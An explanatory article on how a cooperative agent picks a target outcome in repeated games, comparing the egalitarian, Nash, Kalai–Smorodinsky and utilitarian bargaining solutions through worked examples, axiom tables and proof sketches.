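# Choosing a cooperative target in repeated games: egalitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian solutions

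## Why does a cooperative agent need a rule for choosing its target?

A repeated game models an ongoing relationship in which two players face the same choice round after round. In each round they act at the same time, receive payoffs that depend on both actions, and see what the other did before the next round begins. Economists use repeated games to study price wars, treaties and other dealings between parties who will meet again, and computer scientists use them to design software agents that have to work with people or other software.

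An agent that wants to cooperate in a repeated game has to choose which arrangement to aim for, because there are usually many that would leave both players better off than conflict, and they divide the benefit differently. Bargaining theory, the study of how two parties share a benefit that neither can get alone, offers four well-known rules for choosing one. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two players' gains. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, and the utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could hope for.

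### What two players can reach together

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which players can cooperate but are tempted to defect. Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* uses the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

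Each cell is a joint action, which consists of one action by each player in the same round. A player's average payoff is their payoff per round over the whole repeated game. If both cooperate in every round, the average payoffs are (3, 3). If they take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each alternates between earning 5 and 0, so the averages are (2.5, 2.5). If they repeat a cycle of two rounds of mutual cooperation and one round in which only player 1 defects, player 1 averages 11/3, about 3.67, and player 2 averages 2.

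By varying the cycle, the players can reach any weighted average of the four cells, or come as close to it as they like. The set of all these averages is the feasible set, which on a graph is a solid four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). The figure is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Munoz de Cote and Littman explain in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* that players who can produce two pairs of payoffs can also produce any pair in between by alternating over successive rounds. A coin flip that both players can see would give the same expected payoffs within a single round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that players without such a coin can imitate it by playing each joint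 action as often as the coin would have called for it.

### What threats can hold in place

Players who reach a pair of payoffs may not keep it, since one of them may do better for a round by breaking the pattern. The prospect of retaliation deters this, and the security level measures how far retaliation can go. A player's security level is the highest average payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the dilemma above it is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 and a partner who always defects can hold that player to 1. In two-player games generally, if the players may randomise, the security level is also the lowest average payoff to which a hostile partner can hold the player.

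The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. It establishes that any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their security levels can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it shares only a name with the Nash bargaining solution. UBC's *Proof of the Folk Theorem*, a short teaching note, sketches how to construct such an equilibrium. The players repeat a cycle of joint actions that gives them the chosen average payoffs. If one player departs from the cycle, the other holds it to its security level from then on. The gain from a single round adds nothing to an average over infinitely many rounds, and the deviator averages no more than its security level afterwards, so neither player benefits from deviating.

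Punishing forever may also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat hard to believe. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two sufficiently patient players don't need permanent punishment. After a deviation, each keeps the other's payoff low for a limited number of rounds, then both return to the cycle. But if the players know which round is last, the only equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin add that experiments suggest people cooperate anyway when there are many rounds.

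### "Cooperate" does not name an outcome

The folk theorem shows that self-interested players can sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also sustain many other outcomes, which is a problem for an agent that has to choose one. In the dilemma above, (3, 3), (2.5, 2.5) and the lopsided (3.67, 2) are all sustainable.

Pareto efficiency rules out some of these outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one player and no worse for the other. Taking turns at defection is not efficient, because (3, 3) is better for both players. The lopsided cycle is efficient, because any change that helps player 2 hurts player 1. So is every other point on the two upper edges of the figure. Infinitely many of these points also give both players more than their security levels, from near (1, 4.33) through (3, 3) to near (4.33, 1).

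Even in games resembling the prisoner's dilemma, the right target depends on the payoffs. Mutual cooperation looks like the obvious choice because it is symmetric and takes only one joint action, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) describes these games as having "a single salient notion" of cooperation. But *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis et al., 2020) gives a game with the same payoff ordering in which another target is better for both players. Each player gets 0.8 from mutual cooperation and 0.3 from mutual defection. A lone defector gets 1.8, while the cooperating partner gets 0.1 if that is player 1 or 0 if it is player 2. If the players take turns defecting alone, they average 0.95 and 0.9, so both get less if an agent equates cooperating with the action labelled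 "cooperate".

The same game shows that efficiency alone is a poor guide to choosing a target. The total payoff is largest, at 1.9, when player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects in every round. A sensible player 1 would reject this target because it gives them an average of 0.1, while defecting in every round would guarantee them 0.3.

In the battle of the sexes, which many authors now call Bach or Stravinsky, even the appearance of an obvious answer goes. Two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses these payoffs:

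| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Always meeting at A is efficient, and so is always meeting at B or dividing the rounds between them in any way. Each of these arrangements gives both players more than the roughly 4.1 that each can guarantee by randomising. But if player 1 regards "always A" as the cooperative outcome, player 2 regards "always B" as the cooperative outcome, and each keeps playing its part, they never meet. Both then average 0, which is less than either could have guaranteed without cooperating, even though neither has cheated.

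This game has a natural compromise. Alternating gives each player 8.5, and because the payoffs are mirror images, no impartial standard ranks anything above it. Stastny and colleagues therefore focus on asymmetric games. In their example, the players get (4, 1) if they meet at one option, (2, 2) if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. Always choosing (4, 1) gives the largest total, always choosing (2, 2) gives the worse-off player the most, and an even mixture of the two, which averages (3, 1.5), gives the largest product of payoffs. Each choice follows a respectable principle, and two companies that train their agents separately could easily build in different ones. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Impartial standards can still rule out some options. If the efficient options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour (1,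 11), which has the smaller total, the larger inequality and the lower minimum.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave this kind of situation its standard form. Two people have a bargaining problem when they can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". The problem consists of a convex feasible set and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the players are assumed to receive if they reach no agreement. Each player's payoff at the disagreement point is that player's fallback, and a player's gain is their payoff minus their fallback. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes the feasible set and the disagreement point and returns one outcome.

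Nash used lotteries over agreements to get a convex set of payoffs, whereas players in a repeated game can get one by alternating between outcomes. The disagreement point needs more care. In the case Nash treated, neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent, so the meaning of "no cooperation" was clear. Players in a repeated game can hurt each other, so any analysis has to specify what happens if they fail to agree. Munoz de Cote and Littman use the pair of security levels, as do Tossou and colleagues, but other choices are possible and can change the solution.

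Nash took the payoffs to be cardinal utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences over lotteries as well as over sure things. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a Buick for certain and tossing a coin for a Cadillac or nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the Cadillac has a utility of 10, the Buick has a utility of 5. If u represents the person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperatures. Nash set the utility of each person's fallback to zero, which fixed the zero point of each scale but not its unit.

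The tables above therefore do not show that player 1 enjoys A more than player 2 does, even though player 1 gets 10 there and player 2 gets 7. That conclusion requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and preferences over lotteries do not provide one. Even the "equal" split of 8.5 each is equal only on the particular scales used in the table.

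### From a solution to a target

A bargaining solution gives a point, which is a pair of payoffs, but an agent needs actions to play. A target is that point together with the sequence of joint actions that produces it, which the agent proposes and tries to sustain. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's method, the agent computes both players' security levels and uses them as the disagreement point. It then applies its chosen rule to find the best point in the feasible set, and finds joint actions whose payoffs average to that point. Finally, it adds threats to deter the partner from deviating.

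The search for joint actions is easier than it sounds because two are always enough to reach an efficient point. Every efficient point lies on an edge of the feasible set, and each edge connects two corners, each of which is a single joint action. For games written out as tables, computation isn't a serious obstacle either. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed how to find equilibrium strategies of this kind in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the game.

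In the concert game with (8.5, 8.5) as the target, player 1 picks A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, and watches whether player 2 does the same. If player 2 always picks B instead, player 1 can start choosing at random, picking A with probability 10/17. Player 2 then averages about 4.1 whatever it does, less than half of what it would get at the target. The designer decides how soon player 1 returns to alternating once player 2 cooperates again. Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy, a generalisation of tit-for-tat, resumes its part one round after its partner does.

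The target has to be worth proposing, so it should be efficient, or nearly so, and give the agent a payoff clearly above its security level.

The target also has to be acceptable to the partner, which is harder. The partner must get more than its security level, but that may not be enough. In the concert game, a stubborn player 2 turns down 8.5 in the hope of 10, and no threat can show whether that hope is reasonable. A partner who recognises the principle behind an offer has a reason to stop holding out, and this is much of the reason to choose a target using a bargaining solution.

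Finally, the partner must be able to recognise the target from play, because the players can often communicate only through their actions. In Littman and Stone's experiments, the Godfather strategy played the prisoner's dilemma for 30,000 rounds against simple programs that learn by trial and error which action yields more reward. A learner that could remember its own previous action averaged 2.95 per round over the final 5,000 rounds, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation, while one without that memory averaged 1.38. Godfather's threat was the same in both cases, but the learner without memory could not connect a punishment with the action that triggered it.

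An agent can recognise its partner's pattern and still fail to coordinate with it. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, with a partner that simply alternated between the two options of a battle of the sexes, as people commonly do. GPT-4 failed to match the alternation over ten rounds, even though it could predict it when asked, a point the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It coordinated better once Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is more useful for designing a target than for judging language models. A partner that can fail to follow plain alternation can also fail to follow a subtler pattern.

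These demands conflict. In Tossou and colleagues' game, an exactly equal split gives each player about 0.926 per round, but it requires a 35-round cycle in which player 2 defects alone 18 times and player 1 defects alone 17 times. If they simply alternate, player 1 gets 0.95 and player 2 gets 0.9. A partner could learn this simpler pattern within a few rounds, and player 2 would lose less than 0.03 per round compared with the equal split.

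## What do the four solutions choose in the same game?

The four rules often agree, so comparing them requires a game that distinguishes them. In the asymmetric concert game from Stastny and colleagues, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the same even mixture if both fallbacks are 0. But all four solutions differ in a game with two projects, where each player chooses project A, project B or staying out in each round.

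| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 15, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Either player can hold the other to a payoff of 0 by staying out, so both security levels are 0. If the fallback payoffs are also 0, each player's gain equals their payoff.

If the players choose B together in a share q of the rounds and A together in the rest, their average payoffs are (5 + 10q, 5 − 5q). The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 5) and (15, 0), and the efficient outcomes are the points on the edge from (5, 5) to (15, 0). All four rules choose a point on that edge, so an agent that picks a rule is in effect picking q.

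In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are the two players' average payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks.

### The egalitarian solution and the equal-gain line

The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains:

min(x₁ − d₁, x₂ − d₂)

Player 2 never gets more than player 1 on the efficient edge, so the smaller gain is 5 − 5q, which is largest when q = 0. The egalitarian target is therefore to choose A in every round, which gives (5, 5).

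*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes the egalitarian solution geometrically. Both players gain equally along a 45-degree line from the disagreement point, and the solution is the point where that line leaves the feasible set. In this game, the line runs up the left side of the triangle and leaves at (5, 5).

Despite its name, the egalitarian solution can give the players unequal gains. Suppose project A paid (9, 3) instead of (5, 5). Every mixture of A and B would then give player 1 more than player 2, and the only equal outcome would be (0, 0). The egalitarian solution maximizes the smaller gain, so it would choose (9, 3), where player 2's gain is largest. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm checks for this case first by finding the best outcome for each player. If player 2's best outcome still leaves player 2 with the smaller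 gain, that outcome is the solution, and the same test applies to player 1. If neither test succeeds, the algorithm searches for the point where the equal-gain line crosses the boundary.

Unequal gains can also come from a tie. Suppose A still paid (5, 5) but B paid (15, 5). The smaller gain would be 5 under either project, so a rule that looked only at the smaller gain could not choose between them, although B is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Economists usually break the tie by choosing the project with the larger gain for the other player, which selects (15, 5). They call this rule leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, constructs it by raising everyone's payoff together until someone can gain no more, then continuing to raise the payoffs of those who still can. Without the tie-break, the equal-gain line would stop at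 (5, 5), and player 1 would miss out on 10 units per round.

Kıbrıs avoids part of this difficulty by assuming free disposal, which means that players can always throw away some of their gains. In the version with A at (9, 3), free disposal would make (3, 3) feasible, and this point is on the equal-gain line. But (3, 3) is worse for player 1 than (9, 3) and no better for player 2, so an agent looking for an efficient target would still need the tie-break.

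### The Nash solution and the product curve

The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

The rule considers only outcomes that give both players at least their fallbacks. Otherwise two large losses could multiply to a large positive number.

In the two-project game, the Nash product is (5 + 10q)(5 − 5q), or 25(1 + q − 2q²). Its slope is 25(1 − 4q), which is zero at q = 1/4. The Nash target is therefore three rounds of A for every round of B, with average payoffs of (7.5, 3.75). This gives a product of about 28.1, compared with 25 if the players always choose A.

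The Nash solution stops at one round of B in four because a small move towards B raises the product of the payoffs only while player 1's percentage gain exceeds player 2's percentage loss. Starting from always A, moving one round in a hundred to B adds 0.1 to player 1's average payoff, a rise of 2%, and takes 0.05 from player 2's, a fall of 1%. As more rounds move to B, the same 0.1 becomes a smaller percentage of player 1's growing payoff, and the same 0.05 becomes a larger percentage of player 2's shrinking payoff. At q = 1/4 both are about 1.3%, and any further move towards B lowers the product.

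On the graph, all the points with a given product lie on a hyperbola, a curve that approaches the two axes without reaching them. Higher products lie on curves further out. Nash drew the solution as the point at which one of these curves just touches the feasible set. A straight edge allows a shortcut: extend it until it meets both axes and take the midpoint. The edge in this game, once extended, runs from (15, 0) to (0, 7.5), and halfway along is (7.5, 3.75). (If the midpoint falls on the extension, outside the feasible set, the best point on the edge is the end nearest to it.)

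### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the line to the ideal point

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that starts from the ideal point, which pairs the best payoff each player could get while the other still receives at least the fallback. Player 1 could get 15 if they always chose B, and player 2 could get 5 if they always chose A, so the ideal point is (15, 5). The players can't reach it because no single plan gives both payoffs.

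With m₁ and m₂ for the two ideal payoffs, the solution is the efficient outcome at which

(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

In the two-project game this becomes (5 + 10q)/15 = (5 − 5q)/5, which gives q = 2/5. The target is three rounds of A for every two of B, with average payoffs of (9, 3). Each player gets 60% of the most they could get. The solution lies where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, (15, 5), crosses the efficient edge. The egalitarian solution is found the same way, but with a line that rises at 45 degrees.

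Anyone programming this rule has to decide whether a player's ideal payoff is their best in the whole feasible set or only among outcomes that give the other player at least their fallback. Kıbrıs mentions the unrestricted version as a variant, and the formula that Stastny and colleagues give is also unrestricted. Both versions give (15, 5) here. They differ in Tossou and colleagues' game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which players do better by taking turns defecting. Player 1's ideal payoff in that game is about 1.52 with the restriction and 1.8 without it. The restricted version selects about (0.91, 0.94), and the unrestricted version selects an equal split of about 0.93 each. The difference is small, but two agents that both claim to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could still propose different cycles.

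### The utilitarian solution and the line of constant sum

The utilitarian solution maximises x₁ + x₂. In the two-project game the sum is 10 + 5q, because each round moved from A to B raises player 1's payoff by 10 and lowers player 2's by 5. The sum is therefore largest at q = 1, where the players always choose B and get (15, 0).

Outcomes with the same sum of payoffs lie on a straight line with a slope of −1. The utilitarian solution is the point where the highest such line touches the feasible set. In a game written as a table, the set's boundary consists of straight edges, so this point is normally a corner, which corresponds to a single joint action. A utilitarian agent can therefore usually reach its target by repeating one joint action. This makes the target easy to recognise, but the rule rarely compromises between two joint actions.

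The exception is an edge with the same slope as the line. If project B paid (10, 0), every mixture of A and B would have a total of 10, and the rule would not choose among the points from (5, 5) to (10, 0). Kıbrıs suggests breaking such ties at the midpoint, here (7.5, 2.5), though this does not follow from maximising the sum.

The formula also contains no fallbacks, so the rule can leave a player with less than they could guarantee alone, as it does in Tossou and colleagues' game. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the choice to outcomes that give both players at least their fallbacks fixes this. The restriction doesn't help player 2 in the two-project game, because player 2's payoff of 0 already equals their fallback.

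### The four answers side by side

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes bargaining as optimising several objectives relative to a reference point. The objectives are the players' payoffs, which an agent usually can't maximise all at once, and the reference point is the pair of fallbacks. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are three ways of turning these objectives into one number that an ordinary optimiser can work on. The paper leaves out the utilitarian rule, but that rule also fits the description, as the simplest case. It doesn't need the reference point, because subtracting the fallbacks lowers every outcome's total by the same amount.

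The table below scores each target on all four measures.

| Rule | Average payoffs | Rounds of A to B | Smaller gain | Product of gains | Share of largest possible gain (player 1, player 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 5, 5 | all A | 5 | 25 | 33%, 100% | 10 |
| Nash | 7.5, 3.75 | 3 to 1 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 50%, 75% | 11.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9, 3 | 3 to 2 | 3 | 27 | 60%, 60% | 12 |
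| Utilitarian | 15, 0 | all B | 0 | 0 | 100%, 0% | 15 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets are close by most of these measures, so an agent using one would lose little by accepting the other. The utilitarian target is far from the other three.

Over 20 rounds, player 2 would collect 100 under the egalitarian solution, 75 under Nash, 60 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and nothing under the utilitarian solution. Player 1 would collect 100, 150, 180 and 300, respectively.

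Only player 1 has a reason to object to the egalitarian target, since player 2 gets 5 per round, the most they can get in this game. Player 1 gives up 10 in every round of A so that player 2 can have that 5.

Under the Nash target, player 2 works for nothing in one round out of four and ends up with half as much as player 1. Player 2 could fairly object, but giving up 1.25 per round adds 2.5 to player 1's average. Whether that justifies the sacrifice depends on whether a unit means the same thing to both players. The Nash rule can be applied without knowing this, because it compares percentage changes.

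Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 2 gets nothing in two rounds out of five and receives a third of what player 1 does overall. An agent can defend this by pointing out that both players get 60% of their best outcome. But this may not console player 2, since player 1 receives more because its best outcome is higher.

The utilitarian target gives player 2 no self-interested reason to take part. Player 2 would get the same payoff by staying out, while player 1 would lose the whole 15. Player 1 also has no useful threat. Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky target, player 1 can withhold rounds of A if player 2 refuses to join in B. The utilitarian target is to always choose B, so there are no rounds of A to withhold. Player 2 might still take part out of goodwill.

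All four solutions could agree on an outcome if player 1 could share the 15. Nash considered bargainers who can pay each other money and who value money in proportion to its amount. They do best to pick the deal with the largest total profit and use payments to split it equally. In the two-project game, with payoffs measured in money, the players would always choose B and player 1 would pay player 2 7.5 per round. Each would get 7.5, compared with 5 from always choosing A. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would all select this split, and no outcome would have a larger sum. Without such payments, the solutions differ partly because the players can only move payoff between them by changing which project they choose, and player 1 loses two units for each unit player 2 gains this way.

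### When the rules agree

In a symmetric game where both players have the same fallback, all four solutions can choose the same equal outcome. A game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). For any unequal outcome (a, b), they can each get the average of a and b by alternating between the two outcomes or tossing a coin that both can see. The sum, which the utilitarian solution maximizes, stays the same. The smaller gain, which the egalitarian solution maximizes, is at least as large. So is the product of the gains, which the Nash solution maximizes, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The ideal point also gives both players the same payoff, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky line from the fallback to the ideal point is the equal-gain line.

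In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, all four rules select (3, 3). In the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all select (8.5, 8.5). The utilitarian rule allows this equal split but doesn't require it, because the payoffs total 17 whether the players alternate or always meet at A.

This argument depends on the coin or the alternation. If the two concertgoers had to settle on one venue for good, they could reach only (10, 7) or (7, 10), which would tie under all four rules. A symmetric game played once without a shared coin can therefore leave an agent with no way to choose between outcomes, while in the repeated version the obvious solution is to alternate.

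The choice of rule matters when the payoffs aren't symmetric, but it's hard to predict which player a given rule will favour. In the two-project game, player 2 does better under Nash than under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The reverse is true in an example from Kıbrıs, where the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff t, from 0 to 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. If they agree, the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is the square root of t. Otherwise, both get 0.

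The Nash solution sets the tariff at 1/3, which gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets it at about 0.38 and gives both sides 0.62, so this time the player who gets less under Nash does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The egalitarian solution is the same, because each side can gain at most 1 and equal fractions of that maximum are equal gains. The utilitarian solution sets the tariff at 1/4, where the sum is largest, and gives the Union 0.75 and the candidate 0.5. It is still the worst of the four for the candidate, but it no longer leaves the weaker side with nothing, because the boundary here is a curve. As the tariff falls, each further cut takes more from the candidate than the last, and below 1/4 it takes more than the Union gains.

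## Which principles does each solution satisfy, and which does it give up?

A rule that favours one player in one game may favour the other in the next, so an agent can't choose a rule just by looking at payoffs in particular games. Bargaining theorists therefore compare rules by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom is a property that a rule should have in every game, such as never choosing an outcome that both players could improve on. Each of the field's main theorems shows that only one rule satisfies a certain set of axioms, so anyone who accepts those axioms has to accept the rule.

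Axioms may also help agents coordinate. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents that must settle on a compromise without communicating. Treutlein argues that they are more likely to arrive at the same rule if it follows from plausible axioms, because each agent that looks for such axioms has some reason to think the others are looking too. This is a judgement of psychological plausibility, which Treutlein does not support with a game-theoretic analysis.

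### The axioms

In the table below, S is the feasible set, d is the disagreement point, and F(S, d) is the outcome the rule chooses, in which player i gets Fᵢ(S, d). T is a larger feasible set that contains S. Player i's ideal payoff is mᵢ(S, d), and j is the other player.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No feasible outcome is better for one player and no worse for the other. | No y in S has y₁ ≥ F₁ and y₂ ≥ F₂ with either inequality strict. |
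| Weak efficiency | No feasible outcome is better for both players. | No y in S has y₁ > F₁ and y₂ > F₂. |
| Symmetry | If swapping the players leaves the game unchanged, they get equal payoffs. | If d₁ = d₂ and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then F₁ = F₂. |
| Scale invariance | Rescaling a player's payoffs rescales the answer in the same way. | If λ(x) = (a₁x₁ + b₁, a₂x₂ + b₂) with a₁, a₂ > 0, then F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)). |
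| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing outcomes that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. | If S ⊆ T and F(T, d) is in S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d). |
| Individual monotonicity | New options don't hurt a player if they leave the other player's ideal payoff unchanged. | If S ⊆ T and mⱼ(S, d) = mⱼ(T, d), then Fᵢ(S, d) ≤ Fᵢ(T, d). |
| Strong monotonicity | New options never hurt either player. | If S ⊆ T, then Fᵢ(S, d) ≤ Fᵢ(T, d) for both players. |

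Nash assumed only weak efficiency. He didn't list scale invariance as a separate assumption because it follows from treating payoffs as cardinal utilities.

The next table shows which axioms each rule satisfies. It assumes two players, a convex feasible set with at least one outcome that both players prefer to the disagreement point, and free disposal.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
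|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, with the tie-break | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian, without the tie-break | Weak only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes, if it splits ties evenly | No | Yes, except in ties | No | No |

The utilitarian rule is an exception because it splits ties at the midpoint. In the version of the two-project game where B yields (10, 0), that midpoint is (7.5, 2.5). If the players could choose B in at most 60% of rounds, the tied outcomes would run from (5, 5) to (8, 2) and the midpoint would move to (6.5, 3.5), even though (7.5, 2.5) would still be available.

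Stastny and colleagues give a similar table for designers of learning agents, but it wrongly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as satisfying "resource monotonicity". They define this to mean that raising the payoff from any joint plan never makes a player worse off. If project B paid (12, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give player 2 about 3.16 per round. Raising player 1's payoff from B to 15 would lower player 2's payoff to 3. The solution does satisfy individual monotonicity, but that axiom doesn't protect player 2 here because player 1's ideal payoff has changed.

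### Nash's proof

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence. He embedded the game in a larger, symmetric game whose answer is obvious, then removed the outcomes he had added. The steps below apply this proof to the two-project game, where the product of the payoffs is largest at (7.5, 3.75).

1. Divide player 1's payoffs by 7.5 and player 2's by 3.75, which turns the product-maximising outcome into (1, 1). Project A now pays (0.67, 1.33) and project B pays (2, 0). By scale invariance, a rule that picks (1, 1) in the rescaled game must pick (7.5, 3.75) in the original.
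2. Draw the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 through (1, 1). No feasible outcome lies above this line.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to the whole triangle under the line, with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, and (1, 1) is its only efficient outcome with equal payoffs. Efficiency and symmetry therefore require the rule to choose (1, 1) in the triangle.
4. Remove the outcomes that the real game doesn't offer, such as (0, 2). Since (1, 1) is still available, independence requires the rule to keep choosing it.

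No feasible outcome lies above the line in step 2 for any convex set, not only for this triangle. Suppose a feasible outcome (1 + a, 1 + b) lay above it, with a + b greater than 0. The players could play for that outcome in a small share t of the rounds and for (1, 1) in the rest. The product of their average payoffs would then be (1 + ta)(1 + tb), or 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab. When t is small enough, the last term is too small to offset t(a + b), so the product is above 1, which can't happen if (1, 1) has the largest product.

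Nash enclosed the feasible set in a square with one side on the line, and the version with a triangle follows Kıbrıs. Any symmetric shape works if it contains the set and stays below the line.

Dropping symmetry from the list leaves a family of rules, the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise (x₁ − d₁)^p (x₂ − d₂)^(1−p). Economists interpret p as player 1's bargaining power. In the two-project game, p = 0.6 gives (9, 3), the same target as Kalai–Smorodinsky. An agent that saw a partner aim for (9, 3) in this one game couldn't tell whether the partner was following weighted Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky.

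### How a new option can hurt a player

The Nash solution can leave a player worse off after the players discover a useful new option. Suppose they can get payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75) by repeating a single joint action, and get (0, 0) if they fail to coordinate. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75), where the product of the payoffs is about 0.56.

The players then discover a joint action with payoffs (1, 0.7). The feasible set grows to have corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0), and it still contains everything they could reach before. This improves player 2's prospects. When player 1 gets 0.75, for example, player 2 can now get up to 0.775 instead of 0.75, and when player 1 gets 1, player 2 can get up to 0.7 instead of nothing. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), where the product of the payoffs is 0.7, and player 2 loses 0.05 per round.

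Each player's ideal payoff is 1 both before and after the discovery, so the Nash solution fails individual monotonicity. It also fails a weaker condition that Kıbrıs calls restricted monotonicity, which requires that neither player lose from an expansion that leaves both ideal payoffs unchanged. The utilitarian solution changes in exactly the same way in this example, so it fails both conditions too.

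Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity and kept Nash's other axioms. Their rule is the only one that satisfies the new list of axioms. In the example above, its solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), so both players gain from the discovery.

This proof starts from a smaller game, whereas Nash's started from a larger one. In the two-project game, dividing each player's payoffs by their ideal payoff makes the ideal point (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (0.6, 0.6). The smaller game is the figure with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). It's symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (0.6, 0.6). The real game has more options but the same ideal payoffs, so by individual monotonicity each player must get at least 0.6. Only (0.6, 0.6) gives both players that much, so it must be the solution. Kıbrıs credits Alvin Roth with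 observing that this proof needs only restricted monotonicity.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence, so its target can change when other outcomes are ruled out. Suppose an outside limit prevents the players in the two-project game from choosing B in more than 70% of rounds. The original target is still feasible, since it needs B in only 40% of rounds. But the limit lowers player 1's ideal average payoff from 15 to 12, which moves the target from (9, 3) to about (8.18, 3.41), with B in about 32% of rounds. The Nash target of (7.5, 3.75) doesn't change.

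Lifting the limit reverses the move and lowers player 2's payoff from 3.41 to 3, because of options that the players will never fully use. The example therefore shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails strong monotonicity as well as independence.

Both theorems cover two players. For larger groups, Imai kept the rule efficient by normalising the players' utilities and then applying leximin (*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, 1983). This rule also satisfies a limited form of independence, which applies when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged.

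### The cost of never losing from a new option

Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) characterised a family of rules under which new options never hurt anyone. As Kıbrıs presents the two-player result, the egalitarian solution without its tie-break is the only rule that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and translation invariance. Translation invariance is the part of scale invariance that covers adding constants, so adding 3 to one player's payoffs and fallback adds 3 to what that player gets in the solution.

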